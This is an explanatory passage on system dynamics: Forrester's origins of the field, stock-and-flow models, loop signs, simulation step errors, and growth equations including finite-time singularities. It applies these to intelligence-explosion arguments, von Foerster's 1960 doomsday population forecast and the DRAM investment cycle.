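# System dynamics and the claim that technological growth regulates itself

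## What system dynamics is

System dynamics is a method of modelling how things change over time. The modeller describes a factory, a city or an animal population as a set of quantities that build up or run down, writes an equation for each rate of change, and has a computer calculate the results step by step. Modellers focus on feedback. Because the quantities and their rates of change affect each other, a system can grow, settle or swing up and down with no push from outside. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the field in the second half of the 1950s. A team at MIT later used the method to build a model of the world economy, published in 1972, and some writers now draw on system dynamics to argue that technological growth, including in AI, will slow itself down rather than grow uncontrollably.

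### From gun mounts to appliance plants

Forrester came to management from control engineering. During the Second World War he worked at MIT on servomechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts. A servomechanism is a device that continually compares its actual position with its intended one and moves to close the gap. After the war he took on an aircraft flight simulator, which his team first planned as an analog machine but gradually turned into the Whirlwind digital computer. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, adapted from a 1989 speech, Forrester recalls that by 1956 he felt the pioneering days of digital computers were over. He moved to MIT's new management school, where he first considered operations research, the use of mathematics to improve business decisions. But Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, reports that he grew impatient with the discipline because he thought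 it looked for "little efficiencies in the corners".

Managers from General Electric then asked Forrester why their household appliance plants would run three or four shifts and, a few years later, lay off half the staff. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* describes a three-year cycle in employment at the company's Kentucky plants. Nobody was wholly convinced that the business cycle explained it. Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions. On a notebook page with columns for inventories, employees and orders, he worked out by pencil how many people those decision rules would lead the company to hire each week. He found that employment could swing even if incoming orders never changed. The cause lay inside the firm, in sensible-looking rules that reacted to one another. The claim that a technology will slow its own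 growth is of the same type, since it also places the cause of a pattern inside the system.

Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, writes that Forrester proposed computer simulation of "closed loop systems" in place of explicit mathematical solutions in a 27-page memo of 1956. An article in the *Harvard Business Review* followed in 1958, and then the 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*, which gave the field its first name. Forrester's colleague Alexander Pugh had analysed delays in 1957 using integrals and other advanced mathematics, but the book included none of that analysis. Lane suspects this was because its intended readers were general managers. An early reviewer, A. Battersby, mostly admired the book but objected to its advice that a modeller can start with judgmental estimates of the constants and find out later which ones need to be more accurate, which he called a "dangerous doctrine". Lane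 thinks the criticism still merits attention, and it applies to any growth model whose result depends on a guessed number.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and can be measured at an instant, such as the water in a bath or the machines in a country's factories. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, so its units are always per unit of time, such as per year or per second.

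Suppose a new technology has an installed base (the number of units in use) of 1 unit. People buy it because they see it working elsewhere, so each installed unit leads to 0.5 new installations a year. The installed base is the stock and installation is the flow. The flow rises from 0.5 units a year when the stock is 1 unit to 5 units a year when the stock is 10.

The MIT System Dynamics in Education Project's *Road Maps 4* (1993), a self-study guide compiled under Forrester's direction, states that rates depend only on levels and constants. "Rates" and "levels" are older names for flows and stocks. One flow can therefore affect another only by first changing a stock, which then influences the other flow. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, states the practical consequence that feedback can affect only future behaviour, so there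 is always some delay between a change and its effect further round the loop.

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a change in a stock alters that stock's own flows. For example, a larger installed base leads to more installations, which add more units to the base. Modellers call a loop that amplifies a change a reinforcing loop, and engineers call it positive feedback. A balancing loop, or negative feedback, counteracts a change. If a tenth of the units wear out every year, a larger base means that more units are scrapped, which counteracts the increase.

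Two-link loops are easy to judge by eye, but for longer ones modellers use a counting rule. They give each link a plus sign if an increase in the cause makes the effect larger than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign if it makes the effect smaller. The loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. The rule works because each negative link reverses the direction of a change, so two of them cancel. For example, manufacturers may learn to make the technology more cheaply as the installed base grows. More units lower the cost (minus), a higher cost would reduce sales (minus), and sales add units (plus). With two minus signs the loop is reinforcing, even though the cost is falling.

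The sign of a loop gives its direction but not its strength. Two people can agree on every plus and minus in a model of a technology and still disagree about whether the technology will take off, because one thinks the reinforcing loop is much stronger than the other does.

### Two kinds of diagram, and how one of them misleads

A causal-loop diagram consists of words joined by arrows, each with a sign, and takes minutes to draw. The Systems Thinker, a periodical on the subject, recommends such diagrams for capturing a first hypothesis about what causes a pattern and explaining that hypothesis to others. A stock-and-flow diagram takes more work. The modeller draws each stock as a box and each flow as a pipe with a valve, running into or out of the box, then adds thin arrows for the information that sets each valve. The diagram for the installed base has one box, an installation pipe leading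 into it, and an arrow from the box back to the valve.

Readers of a causal-loop diagram cannot see which words stand for stocks and which for flows. George Richardson, a system dynamics scholar, described this problem in "Problems with Causal-Loop Diagrams" (1986). Eleven years later, the same mistake had returned in a new notation that replaced plus and minus with "s" for "same direction" and "o" for "opposite direction". Richardson used the example of an epidemic to show what was wrong with it in "Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited".

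His diagram has three terms: people susceptible to a disease, the infection rate, and people who are sick. It has two loops. More sick people raise the infection rate, which makes more people sick (no negative links, so reinforcing). The infection rate also uses up susceptible people, and having fewer of them lowers the infection rate (one negative link, so balancing). The diagram summarizes these loops fairly, but the arrow from the infection rate to the sick is labeled "s", which by its published definition means that the two change in the same direction. Late in the epidemic the infection rate falls, so by that definition the number of sick people should fall too. In Richardson's model, where for simplicity nobody recovers, it keeps rising, because a lower infection rate still adds sick people, only fewer per week. The arrow to the susceptible people has the same problem, since their number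 keeps shrinking whether the infection rate rises or falls.

The same mistake is easy to make with technology. If yearly installations drop from 100 units to 60 and nothing wears out, the installed base still grows by 60 that year. Someone who reads the arrows as "less installation, so fewer units" mistakes slower growth for decline. This mistake is possible in every complete loop, because each contains a stock and therefore at least one link of this kind.

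The cautious phrase "than it would otherwise have been" does make the definitions correct. Richardson accepts that, but he thinks it hides the problem, because readers need to know that one quantity is a stock and the other is a flow into it. He prefers plus and minus signs, which people can also read as "adds to" and "subtracts from". The Systems Thinker, which had helped to spread the letters, later ran an article, *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, that recommends the signs for the same reason. The MIT guide is stricter and recommends building the model from stocks and flows, then using causal-loop diagrams only to explain it afterwards.

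### Simulating a model by hand

Neither kind of diagram yields a number. For that the modeller writes the flow as an equation and repeats one line of arithmetic:

new stock = old stock + flow × step

Each step is a short period during which the calculation treats the flow as constant. After each step, the modeller recalculates the flow from the new stock and advances the time. Forrester followed this procedure in pencil on his notebook page. *How model equations are solved*, a help page from the modelling-software company isee systems, describes the same sequence: estimating the change in the stocks, recalculating the flows, advancing the time and repeating.

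For the installed base, the flow is 0.5 × stock. Four steps of one year each go like this:

| Year | Old stock (units) | Flow (units a year) | Flow × step (units) | New stock (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 1.6875 | 1.6875 | 5.0625 |

So the calculation gives about 5.06 units after four years, well short of the correct answer, 7.39. That answer comes from an exact formula, which this model is simple enough to have: stock = e^(0.5 × years), where e is about 2.718.

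The gap comes from holding the flow constant within each year. In the first year the table uses a flow of 0.5 from January to December, as if units installed in February could not prompt anyone to buy in June. When growth is continuous they can, and a continuous rate of 0.5 a year raises the stock by 65 per cent over a year instead of 50. Shorter steps let new units count sooner:

| Step | Number of steps | Stock after four years | Shortfall |
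|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 5.06 | 31% |
| 6 months | 8 | 5.96 | 19% |
| 3 months | 16 | 6.58 | 11% |
| 1.5 months | 32 | 6.96 | 6% |
| Exact solution | – | 7.39 | – |

Each halving of the step removes a bit less than half of the remaining error and doubles the number of calculations. This way of stepping through time is called Euler's method. Modelling software also offers Runge-Kutta methods, which calculate the flow several times within each step. The fourth-order version, with the same one-year step, gives 7.38.

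Here the long step gave the wrong growth rate, but the stock still grows by a fixed percentage every year and shows no sign of levelling off. With a balancing loop, a long step can cause much worse errors. The University of Leeds' *Numerical Integration* distinguishes accuracy, how close a simulation stays to the true solution, from stability, whether it stays near the solution at all.

Breierova (1998) illustrates instability in *Mistakes and Misunderstandings*, a teaching paper written under Forrester's supervision. An imaginary firm expects 200 orders a month. Orders jump to 300, and the managers adjust their expectations towards 300 with a time constant of 0.1 months, which she admits is unrealistically fast. Expectations should rise smoothly to 300 and stop. With a time step of 0.25 months, they go to 450, then 75, then 637.5, and reach minus 12,675 by the end of the fourth month. Each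 step multiplies the gap between actual and expected orders by 1 − 0.25/0.1, or −1.5, so the gap changes sign and grows by half every time. At a step of 0.125 months the multiplier is −0.25, and expectations overshoot to 325 before they settle. At 0.0625 months it is 0.375, and expectations no longer overshoot.

None of those swings had anything to do with the firm. System dynamics modellers look for swings and overshoots as signs of feedback and delay, so they could easily mistake this error for a real result. Breierova's remedy is therefore worth the trouble. She recommends halving the step repeatedly and believing a pattern only if it persists. As a rule of thumb, she wants the step to be less than half the shortest delay in the model.

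A simulation that passes this check still shows only what follows from its assumptions, so it is not a forecast. In the chapter, Meadows writes that people usually build such models to explore what would happen under various assumptions. In this example, the base reaches 7.39 units if installations run at 0.5 per unit for four years. The result depends on that rate, which might stay constant, fall or rise as the base grows.

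### The question

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good took the last of those possibilities to its extreme. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, quotes the passage at the start of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many people have since questioned it. In terms of stocks and flows, Good describes a reinforcing loop in which improvement adds to the stock of machine ability, and a larger stock speeds up improvement. The opposite expectation is that growth also strengthens some balancing loop, so that the technology slows as it spreads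 and eventually levels off without anyone having to stop it. A causal-loop diagram can represent either expectation, but they cannot both be right about the same technology over the same period. The question is which of them the method, and the evidence people feed into it, can support.

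## Reinforcing loops and how fast they make things grow

A reinforcing loop does not have to produce explosive growth. With the same loop and starting flow, the installed base from the earlier example could, after four years, be 4 units, about 7.4 units, or infinitely large, depending on how strongly the flow responds as the stock grows.

### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Let x be the installed base and t the time in years. A simple equation covers all three cases:

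dx/dt = r·x^p

The left side is the flow, in units a year. With r = 0.5 and a base of 1 unit, the flow starts at 0.5 units a year whatever the exponent p is. When the base doubles, the flow grows by a factor of 1.41 if p = 0.5, 2 if p = 1 and 2.83 if p = 1.5. Economists would call p an elasticity, because a one per cent larger base raises the flow by p per cent. The exponent might be below 1 if most new units end up next to people who have already seen one, and above 1 if each unit becomes more useful as others buy theirs, as happened with telephones.

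To solve the equation, put everything containing x on one side and integrate (add up the small changes) from the start. For any p other than 1 this gives

x^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)·r·t

With p = 0.5, the square root of x equals 1 + 0.25t, so x = (1 + 0.25t)², which is 4 after four years. With p = 1, the formula doesn't apply, because deriving it involves dividing by 1 − p, which is zero. The solution is instead the exponential e^(0.5t) from the earlier simulation. With p = 1.5, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.25t)². As t approaches 4, 1 − 0.25t shrinks to zero, so x grows past every finite number before the fourth year ends.

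| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity and the growth towards it hyperbolic. For a stock that starts at 1 and any p above 1, the singularity comes after 1/((p − 1)·r) years. With r = 0.5, that is two years if p = 2, twenty if p = 1.1 and two hundred if p = 1.01.

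A quantity can become infinite in a limited time, even though its flow is finite at every moment before, if its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before (0.83 years, then 0.59, and so on). Infinitely many such intervals add up to exactly four years.

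A step-by-step simulation cannot show a singularity directly, because a finite number of steps always gives a finite result. In the p = 1.5 case, the simulation reaches 8.8 units after four years with one-year steps, 17.8 with half-year steps and 40 with three-month steps. Shorter steps made the exponential case approach 7.39, but here the results keep rising however short the steps become, which should make a modeller suspect a singularity.

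When p = 0.5, diminishing returns steadily lower the percentage growth rate, but the base keeps growing without a ceiling. It passes 100 units after 36 years.

Small differences in p are also very hard to measure early on. After one year, p = 1.1 gives 1.67 units and p = 1 gives 1.65. After ten years, they give 1,024 and 148. By year twenty, the quantity is infinite for p = 1.1 and about 22,000 for p = 1.

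### What people mean by running away

System dynamics modellers can use "runaway growth" for any growth that keeps amplifying itself through feedback, with no balancing loop strong enough to slow it. In ordinary use, people use the phrase to make at least three different claims.

Sometimes people just mean exponential growth. The additions get bigger every year (0.65 units in the first year of the example, 2.9 in the fourth), but the percentage growth rate stays constant, and the stock is finite at every date. Others mean faster-than-exponential growth, where the percentage rate itself rises as the stock grows. Some mean growth beyond human control, which depends on both the growth curve and how fast people can notice and respond.

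Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how control could fail without any change in the shape of growth. If AI research kept its present course but ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, and many of the dangers would follow. A measure of progress can also go to infinity without a loss of control. The average time between an AI system's mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, for example, becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on them, and Ord points out that there is nothing paradoxical about a system reaching 100 per cent accuracy.

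People have long confused these claims. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in finite time. He notes that few people, if any, find the last one plausible, yet some critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it involves a mathematical singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. Growth before a weak singularity could be linear or even slower.

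Even if nothing can grow to infinity, growth may still be too fast to control. A company that doubles its machines' abilities every few months could outpace its regulators long before physical limits slow its progress.

### Between exponential growth and infinity

In the equation r·x^p, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity, since every p above 1 has a blow-up time. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing that particular equation. He lets the flow be any function f of the stock:

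dx/dt = f(x)

Growth is eventually faster than exponential if f(x)/x, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. Whether the stock also reaches infinity in finite time is a separate matter. Adding a small amount dx to the stock takes dx/f(x) years, so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from the starting stock to infinity

Ord calls the growth singular if this total is finite. The flow must also stay positive throughout, or the stock stops growing. If the total is infinite, the stock is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

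His main example of the in-between case is f(x) = x·log x. The percentage growth rate is log x, which keeps rising, but too slowly for x to become infinite in a finite time. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. For the installed base, the flow can be 0.5·x·(1 + ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm and the extra 1 keeps the starting flow at 0.5 units a year. The base is then 1.9 units after one year, 5.6 after two, 32.5 after three and 595 after four, and after eight it is still finite but has 24 digits.

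This curve is ahead of the one with p = 1.5 for most of the first four years. The p = 1.5 curve has only 16 units at the end of year three, then shoots up and overtakes it in the last few months of year four. Someone who compared the two in year three would have picked the wrong one as heading for infinity.

Ord's table of growth rates has many more rows, but these show the main kinds:

| Flow in proportion to | How the stock grows | Infinite in finite time? |
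|---|---|---|
| √x | With the square of time | No |
| x | Exponentially | No |
| x·log x | Doubly exponentially | No |
| x·(log x)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| x² | Hyperbolically | Yes |
| e^x | Slower than any hyperbola until the very end | Yes |

Growth in the rows for x·(log x)² and e^x is singular but not hyperbolic. With a flow of 0.5·e^(x−1), for example, the installed base becomes infinite after two years, but it is only about 15.5 units half a minute before that.

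Ord suggests that x·log x, which falls in the in-between zone, could arise if x is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because researchers learn a little from each other. He admits that the zone is narrow in equations of this type, and that something as ordinary as ideas getting harder to find could push growth out of it. But he thinks the zone widens considerably once you account for the time each round of the feedback loop takes.

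For anyone looking at data, the more important point is that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether the integral converges, because the integral runs to infinity. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. That is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects real infinities. Something will stop the process first, perhaps at a level many orders of magnitude above the start, and an equation with a singularity can describe the growth before that point very well. A rising growth rate is therefore worth taking seriously even if the equation is certain to fail eventually.

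### Two ordinary loops that explode together

So far the loop has had only one stock. With two, a singularity can appear even if neither stock could produce one alone.

Suppose that engineering knowledge about the technology, y, also starts at 1, and that each stock multiplies the growth of the other:

dx/dt = 0.5·x·y

dy/dt = 0.5·x·y

If either knowledge or the installed base is held at 1, the other grows exponentially at 0.5 a year. When both can change, they stay equal because they start equal and have equal flows. Replacing y with x then turns the first equation into dx/dt = 0.5·x², which is the case p = 2. The base reaches 2 units after one year and 4 after eighteen months, and becomes infinite at two years.

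The reinforcing loop that runs through both stocks makes the difference. More units bring more knowledge, which brings more units. A researcher who held one stock constant and measured the other would find ordinary exponential growth and miss the loop.

Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, worked out this effect for human population L and technology A, borrowing from an economic growth model by Michael Kremer. With the values they chose for an example, the equations are

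dA/dt = a·L·A

dL/dt = b·L·A^(3/4)

where a and b are constants. If the population is constant, technology grows exponentially, and the reverse also holds. Together they head for a singularity at some time T, with L growing in proportion to 1/(T − t) and A in proportion to 1/(T − t)^(4/3). This is easy to check. A quantity proportional to 1/(T − t) has a growth rate of exactly 1/(T − t), and since A^(3/4) is also proportional to 1/(T − t), the second equation gives L a growth rate of that form. The first does the same for A.

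Hüsler and Sornette find that the singularity remains even if technology would grow more slowly than exponentially at a constant population. They offer the model as an illustration and do not claim that it describes the economy accurately. It also has no balancing loop, so we cannot conclude from it that real population and technology must behave this way. But it does undermine the common inference that a whole system cannot accelerate if each trend, checked separately, grows no faster than exponentially.

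It matters a lot that the stocks multiply each other. If the base and knowledge each had a flow of 0.25·x + 0.25·y, they would still reinforce each other, but the growth would be exponential at the old rate of 0.5. Sandberg describes additive economic models like this, in which each industry supplies inputs to the others, and they usually produce exponential growth. Someone who says that two things feed each other is therefore claiming that the loop is reinforcing, but not specifying whether the stocks add or multiply.

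### World population and Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous attempt to fit a singular curve to real data used human population figures. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the usual view in biology that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. They thought humans might be different because people communicate and form coalitions, which might make a larger population better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions. If so, the growth rate per person would rise with population size.

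They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In terms of the earlier equation, p is about 2.01. The curve differed from the estimates by roughly 7 per cent on average (root mean square), a close fit for two thousand years of history. The year 2026.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was for show, since the stated margin was plus or minus 5.5 years.

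Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found that it puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. The equation clearly stops working at some point in at least one direction.

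UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) wrongly describes the model as exponential. Exponential growth from the formula's own population and growth rate for 1960 would give about 7.5 billion people on November 13, 2026, the predicted doomsday. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the real figure at around 8.3 billion. The model's actual curve already gives 205 billion at the start of 2026.

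#### When the population left the curve

The growth rate fell below the curve before the population did. On the curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1994. Hüsler and Sornette date the peak of the actual growth rate to 1964, at around 2 per cent. So in the 1960s the population was growing faster than the curve and rose above it, and the gap took decades to close.

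During those years the equation looked remarkably accurate. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay on the forecast is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), writes that it beat conventional projections, which repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that the population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. Either way, the growth rate began to fall about three decades before the total population showed that the forecast was wrong, so anyone who checked only the stock would have thought the theory was doing well long after its central assumption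 had failed.

The assumption of a constant exponent is also doubtful before 1960, because a single smooth curve had covered several different periods of growth. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko reanalysed data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster, and accelerated again around 1700. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, he dates the start of the hyperbolic period to that last change and extrapolates a singularity in 2030. Hüsler and Sornette fitted only the years from 1850 to 1965 and got a p of about 3.

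#### What changed

In an interview for Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev attributes the rapid population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, further declines in child mortality could add little to growth. The number of children a woman can have is also limited, so the growth rate could never have kept rising. People also came to want fewer children, and surveys from almost everywhere now find a preference for about two.

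ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the causes of falling birth rates that researchers cite most often: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality. Lower child mortality sped up population growth directly, but it also slowed it, because parents needed fewer births to be confident that some children would survive. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

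#### What the passed date shows

The date passed on 13 November 2026 without adding much evidence, because an infinite population was always impossible and the forecast was bound to fail if taken literally. The useful evidence came in the 1960s, when the growth rate stopped rising. It showed that a close fit over many centuries does not guarantee that the process behind it will continue. Birchenall argues that von Foerster treated passing demographic conditions as a lasting law. He extends the warning to forecasts about technology and AI, where rapid progress may be real without being the start of endless acceleration. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* makes such a forecast, extrapolating a hyperbolic model of innovation to a singularity around 2040.

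Hüsler and Sornette more charitably interpret the singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime, not as a literal prediction. Population growth did change regime, about sixty years before the predicted date. But almost any slowdown before 2026 would have counted as a success under this interpretation, so it is hard to see what could have refuted it. It preserves the equation as a description of the past but leaves very little of the forecast.

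Ediev thinks the close historical fit may reflect a real reinforcing loop, in which more people produced more knowledge, and knowledge helped more people survive. That loop could have worked for centuries and then lost its dominance, so the failure doesn't show that it never existed.

Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to keep the population at a chosen level by cutting the birth rate. Ediev replies that people evidently already had one built in. Growth slowed because parents chose smaller families, and nobody had to be "squeezed to death" first. This is good evidence that accelerating growth can slow without a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that the growth of a technology will do so. Machines do not multiply through the choices of parents, so something else would have to slow their growth.

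## Balancing loops, delays and the meaning of self-regulation

For growth to slow by itself, a balancing loop has to slow it. The simplest kind moves a stock x towards a goal, quickly when the gap is large and slowly when it is small:

dx/dt = (goal − x)/adjustment time

Take a room at 10°C with the thermostat at 18°C and an adjustment time of two hours. The gap is 8 degrees, so the room starts warming at 4 degrees an hour. As the gap shrinks, so does the heating. The exact solution is that the gap equals the starting gap times e^(−t/adjustment time), which puts the room at 15.1°C after two hours, 16.9°C after four and 17.6°C after six. It never passes 18°C. Modellers call this goal-seeking behaviour. (Many real thermostats only switch the furnace on and off, but the loop is the same.)

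In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, Meadows adds a second balancing loop, the leak of heat to the outside. Suppose it is 0°C outdoors, and the leak alone would cool the room with an adjustment time of 20 hours. The room then settles where heating equals loss:

(18 − x)/2 = x/20

This gives 16.4°C. The thermostat is working properly and still misses its goal, which is why people learn to set it a bit high.

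A balancing loop can also be too weak. Suppose the owner fits a smaller furnace that can add at most 1.5 degrees an hour, and the temperature outside falls to −20°C. A room at 10°C then loses 1.5 degrees an hour, which is all the furnace can supply, so the room can't get any warmer however high the thermostat is set. Meadows calls this the loop's breakdown point, where other loops pull the stock away from the goal more strongly than this one can pull it back.

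### What a delay does

So far the furnace has responded to the current temperature, but many loops respond to old information or take a long time to act on it. *Oscillations and temporal signalling in cells* compares such a loop to a person walking towards a mark on the ground. A walker who is slow to realise that they have reached the mark crosses it and has to turn back.

To put a delay into the equation, let x be the distance from the goal, and let k be 1 divided by the adjustment time:

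dx/dt = −k·x(t − delay)

Suppose a company wants an installed base of 1,000 units and has had 900 for some time. With k = 0.5 a year, it starts by adding 50 units a year. If its reports are four years old, the base reaches 1,000 after two years, but the reports still show 900, so the company keeps adding units until year six, when it has 1,150. It then starts removing units, and because its reports are still four years old, it keeps removing them after the base has fallen back to 1,000.

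| Delay | k × delay | What happens to the base |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | Rises smoothly towards 1,000 |
| 2 years | 1 | Peaks at 1,050, dips to 976, settles at 1,000 |
| 4 years | 2 | Peaks at 1,150, drops to 792, then swings ever more widely |

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the exact thresholds. The stock approaches its goal smoothly if the correction rate k times the delay is at most 1/e, about 0.37. If the product is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the stock swings around the goal, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow. For k = 0.5 a year, the thresholds are delays of about 0.74 and 3.14 years.

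The lower threshold comes from how much an old reading exaggerates the gap. In a smooth approach, the gap eventually shrinks at some steady rate m. A reading that is one delay old then shows a gap e^(m × delay) times too large, and the company corrects for that larger gap. The approach can only stay smooth if

m = k·e^(m × delay)

With no delay, m equals k. A six-month delay raises m from 0.5 to about 0.71, so a short delay brings the base to its goal sooner. But when the gap closes faster, the old readings overstate it more, which strengthens the correction further. Once k × delay exceeds 1/e, no value of m satisfies the equation, and the base has to cross the goal.

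At the upper threshold, the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late. When the base passes through its goal, the reports still show the widest gap of the last swing. The company therefore makes its largest correction when none is needed, which pushes the base equally far to the other side. The swings shrink if the delay is shorter, because part of the correction still opposes the current gap, and grow if it is longer, because part of the correction then adds to the gap.

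A steady cycle therefore lasts four times the delay. *When is star formation episodic?* (2008) describes the same ratio in a model of star formation with delayed negative feedback, though in its more extreme cases the cycle lasts closer to five times the delay.

Because k and the delay are multiplied, reacting more strongly to old information is as bad as having older information. Meadows shows this with a car dealer who keeps ten days' worth of sales on the lot. The dealer averages sales over five days, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. When sales rise permanently by 10 per cent, her stock swings up and down. She tries averaging over two days instead of five, which if anything makes the swings slightly worse. Then she tries making up shortfalls in two days instead of three, which makes the swings much worse. They shrink when she makes up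 shortfalls more slowly, over six days.

The thresholds apply to a single fixed delay, but in practice some information arrives sooner than the rest. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, argues that spreading out the delays makes a loop more stable. Haskovec's results cover an exponential spread, in which most of the information is recent and a little is very old. Swings then begin at a lower threshold, once k times the average delay exceeds 0.25, but they always die out. With a fixed delay, the equation also allows swings to grow forever, which is unrealistic because a company can't own fewer than zero machines.

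### The investment cycle in memory chips

Makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, have operated in a delayed balancing loop for decades. A shortage raises prices and profits, the makers add capacity, and the extra chips end the shortage. The Korea Herald's *Why Korean memory giants aren't rushing to expand DRAM supply* reports that building a plant takes roughly three years. Converting an existing line to a newer chip takes months, and output can dip before it rises.

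*The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) follows one such cycle from 2006. Demand for PCs that year exceeded manufacturers' forecasts, and Samsung had moved some DRAM production to flash memory. All the DRAM makers earned unusually high profits, and Taiwan's Powerchip reached an operating margin of 43 per cent in the fourth quarter. They expanded, partly because they expected Microsoft's new Vista operating system to at least double the memory in each PC.

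Windows Vista disappointed chip makers. By the second quarter of 2007, most makers other than Samsung were losing money, yet most stuck to their investment plans, and Samsung's output was 31 per cent higher than a year earlier. Each firm had learned that larger plants and newer processes lowered its cost per chip. So for a while low prices led the industry to make more chips, although the balancing loop depends on low prices reducing output.

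Several makers finally announced production cuts in September 2008, just as the financial crisis reduced demand. The price of one standard chip fell from a high of $2.29 that year to $0.58 in the last quarter. In March 2009 Powerchip was using 23 per cent of its capacity and another Taiwanese maker, ProMOS, 15 per cent. Qimonda had declared bankruptcy that January, and Elpida did the same in 2012.

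The cycle came back, although Lee had predicted that it would fade because only three large makers remained and they could hold back capacity. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*, memory inventories reached 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023. The Korea Herald reports that Samsung's chip division and SK hynix lost a combined 22 trillion won that year. Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023) announced production cuts of nearly 30%. The company's capital spending fell from $11.98 billion in fiscal 2022 (TechPowerUp) to $7.01 billion in fiscal 2023 (Micron, *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook*, 2023). SemiWiki thinks that industry investment fell below what existing plants needed for upkeep, and sees signs that capacity shrank.

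Then AI data centres started buying memory in huge quantities. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Industry revenue that quarter was $53.6 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 it was over $192.6 billion, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

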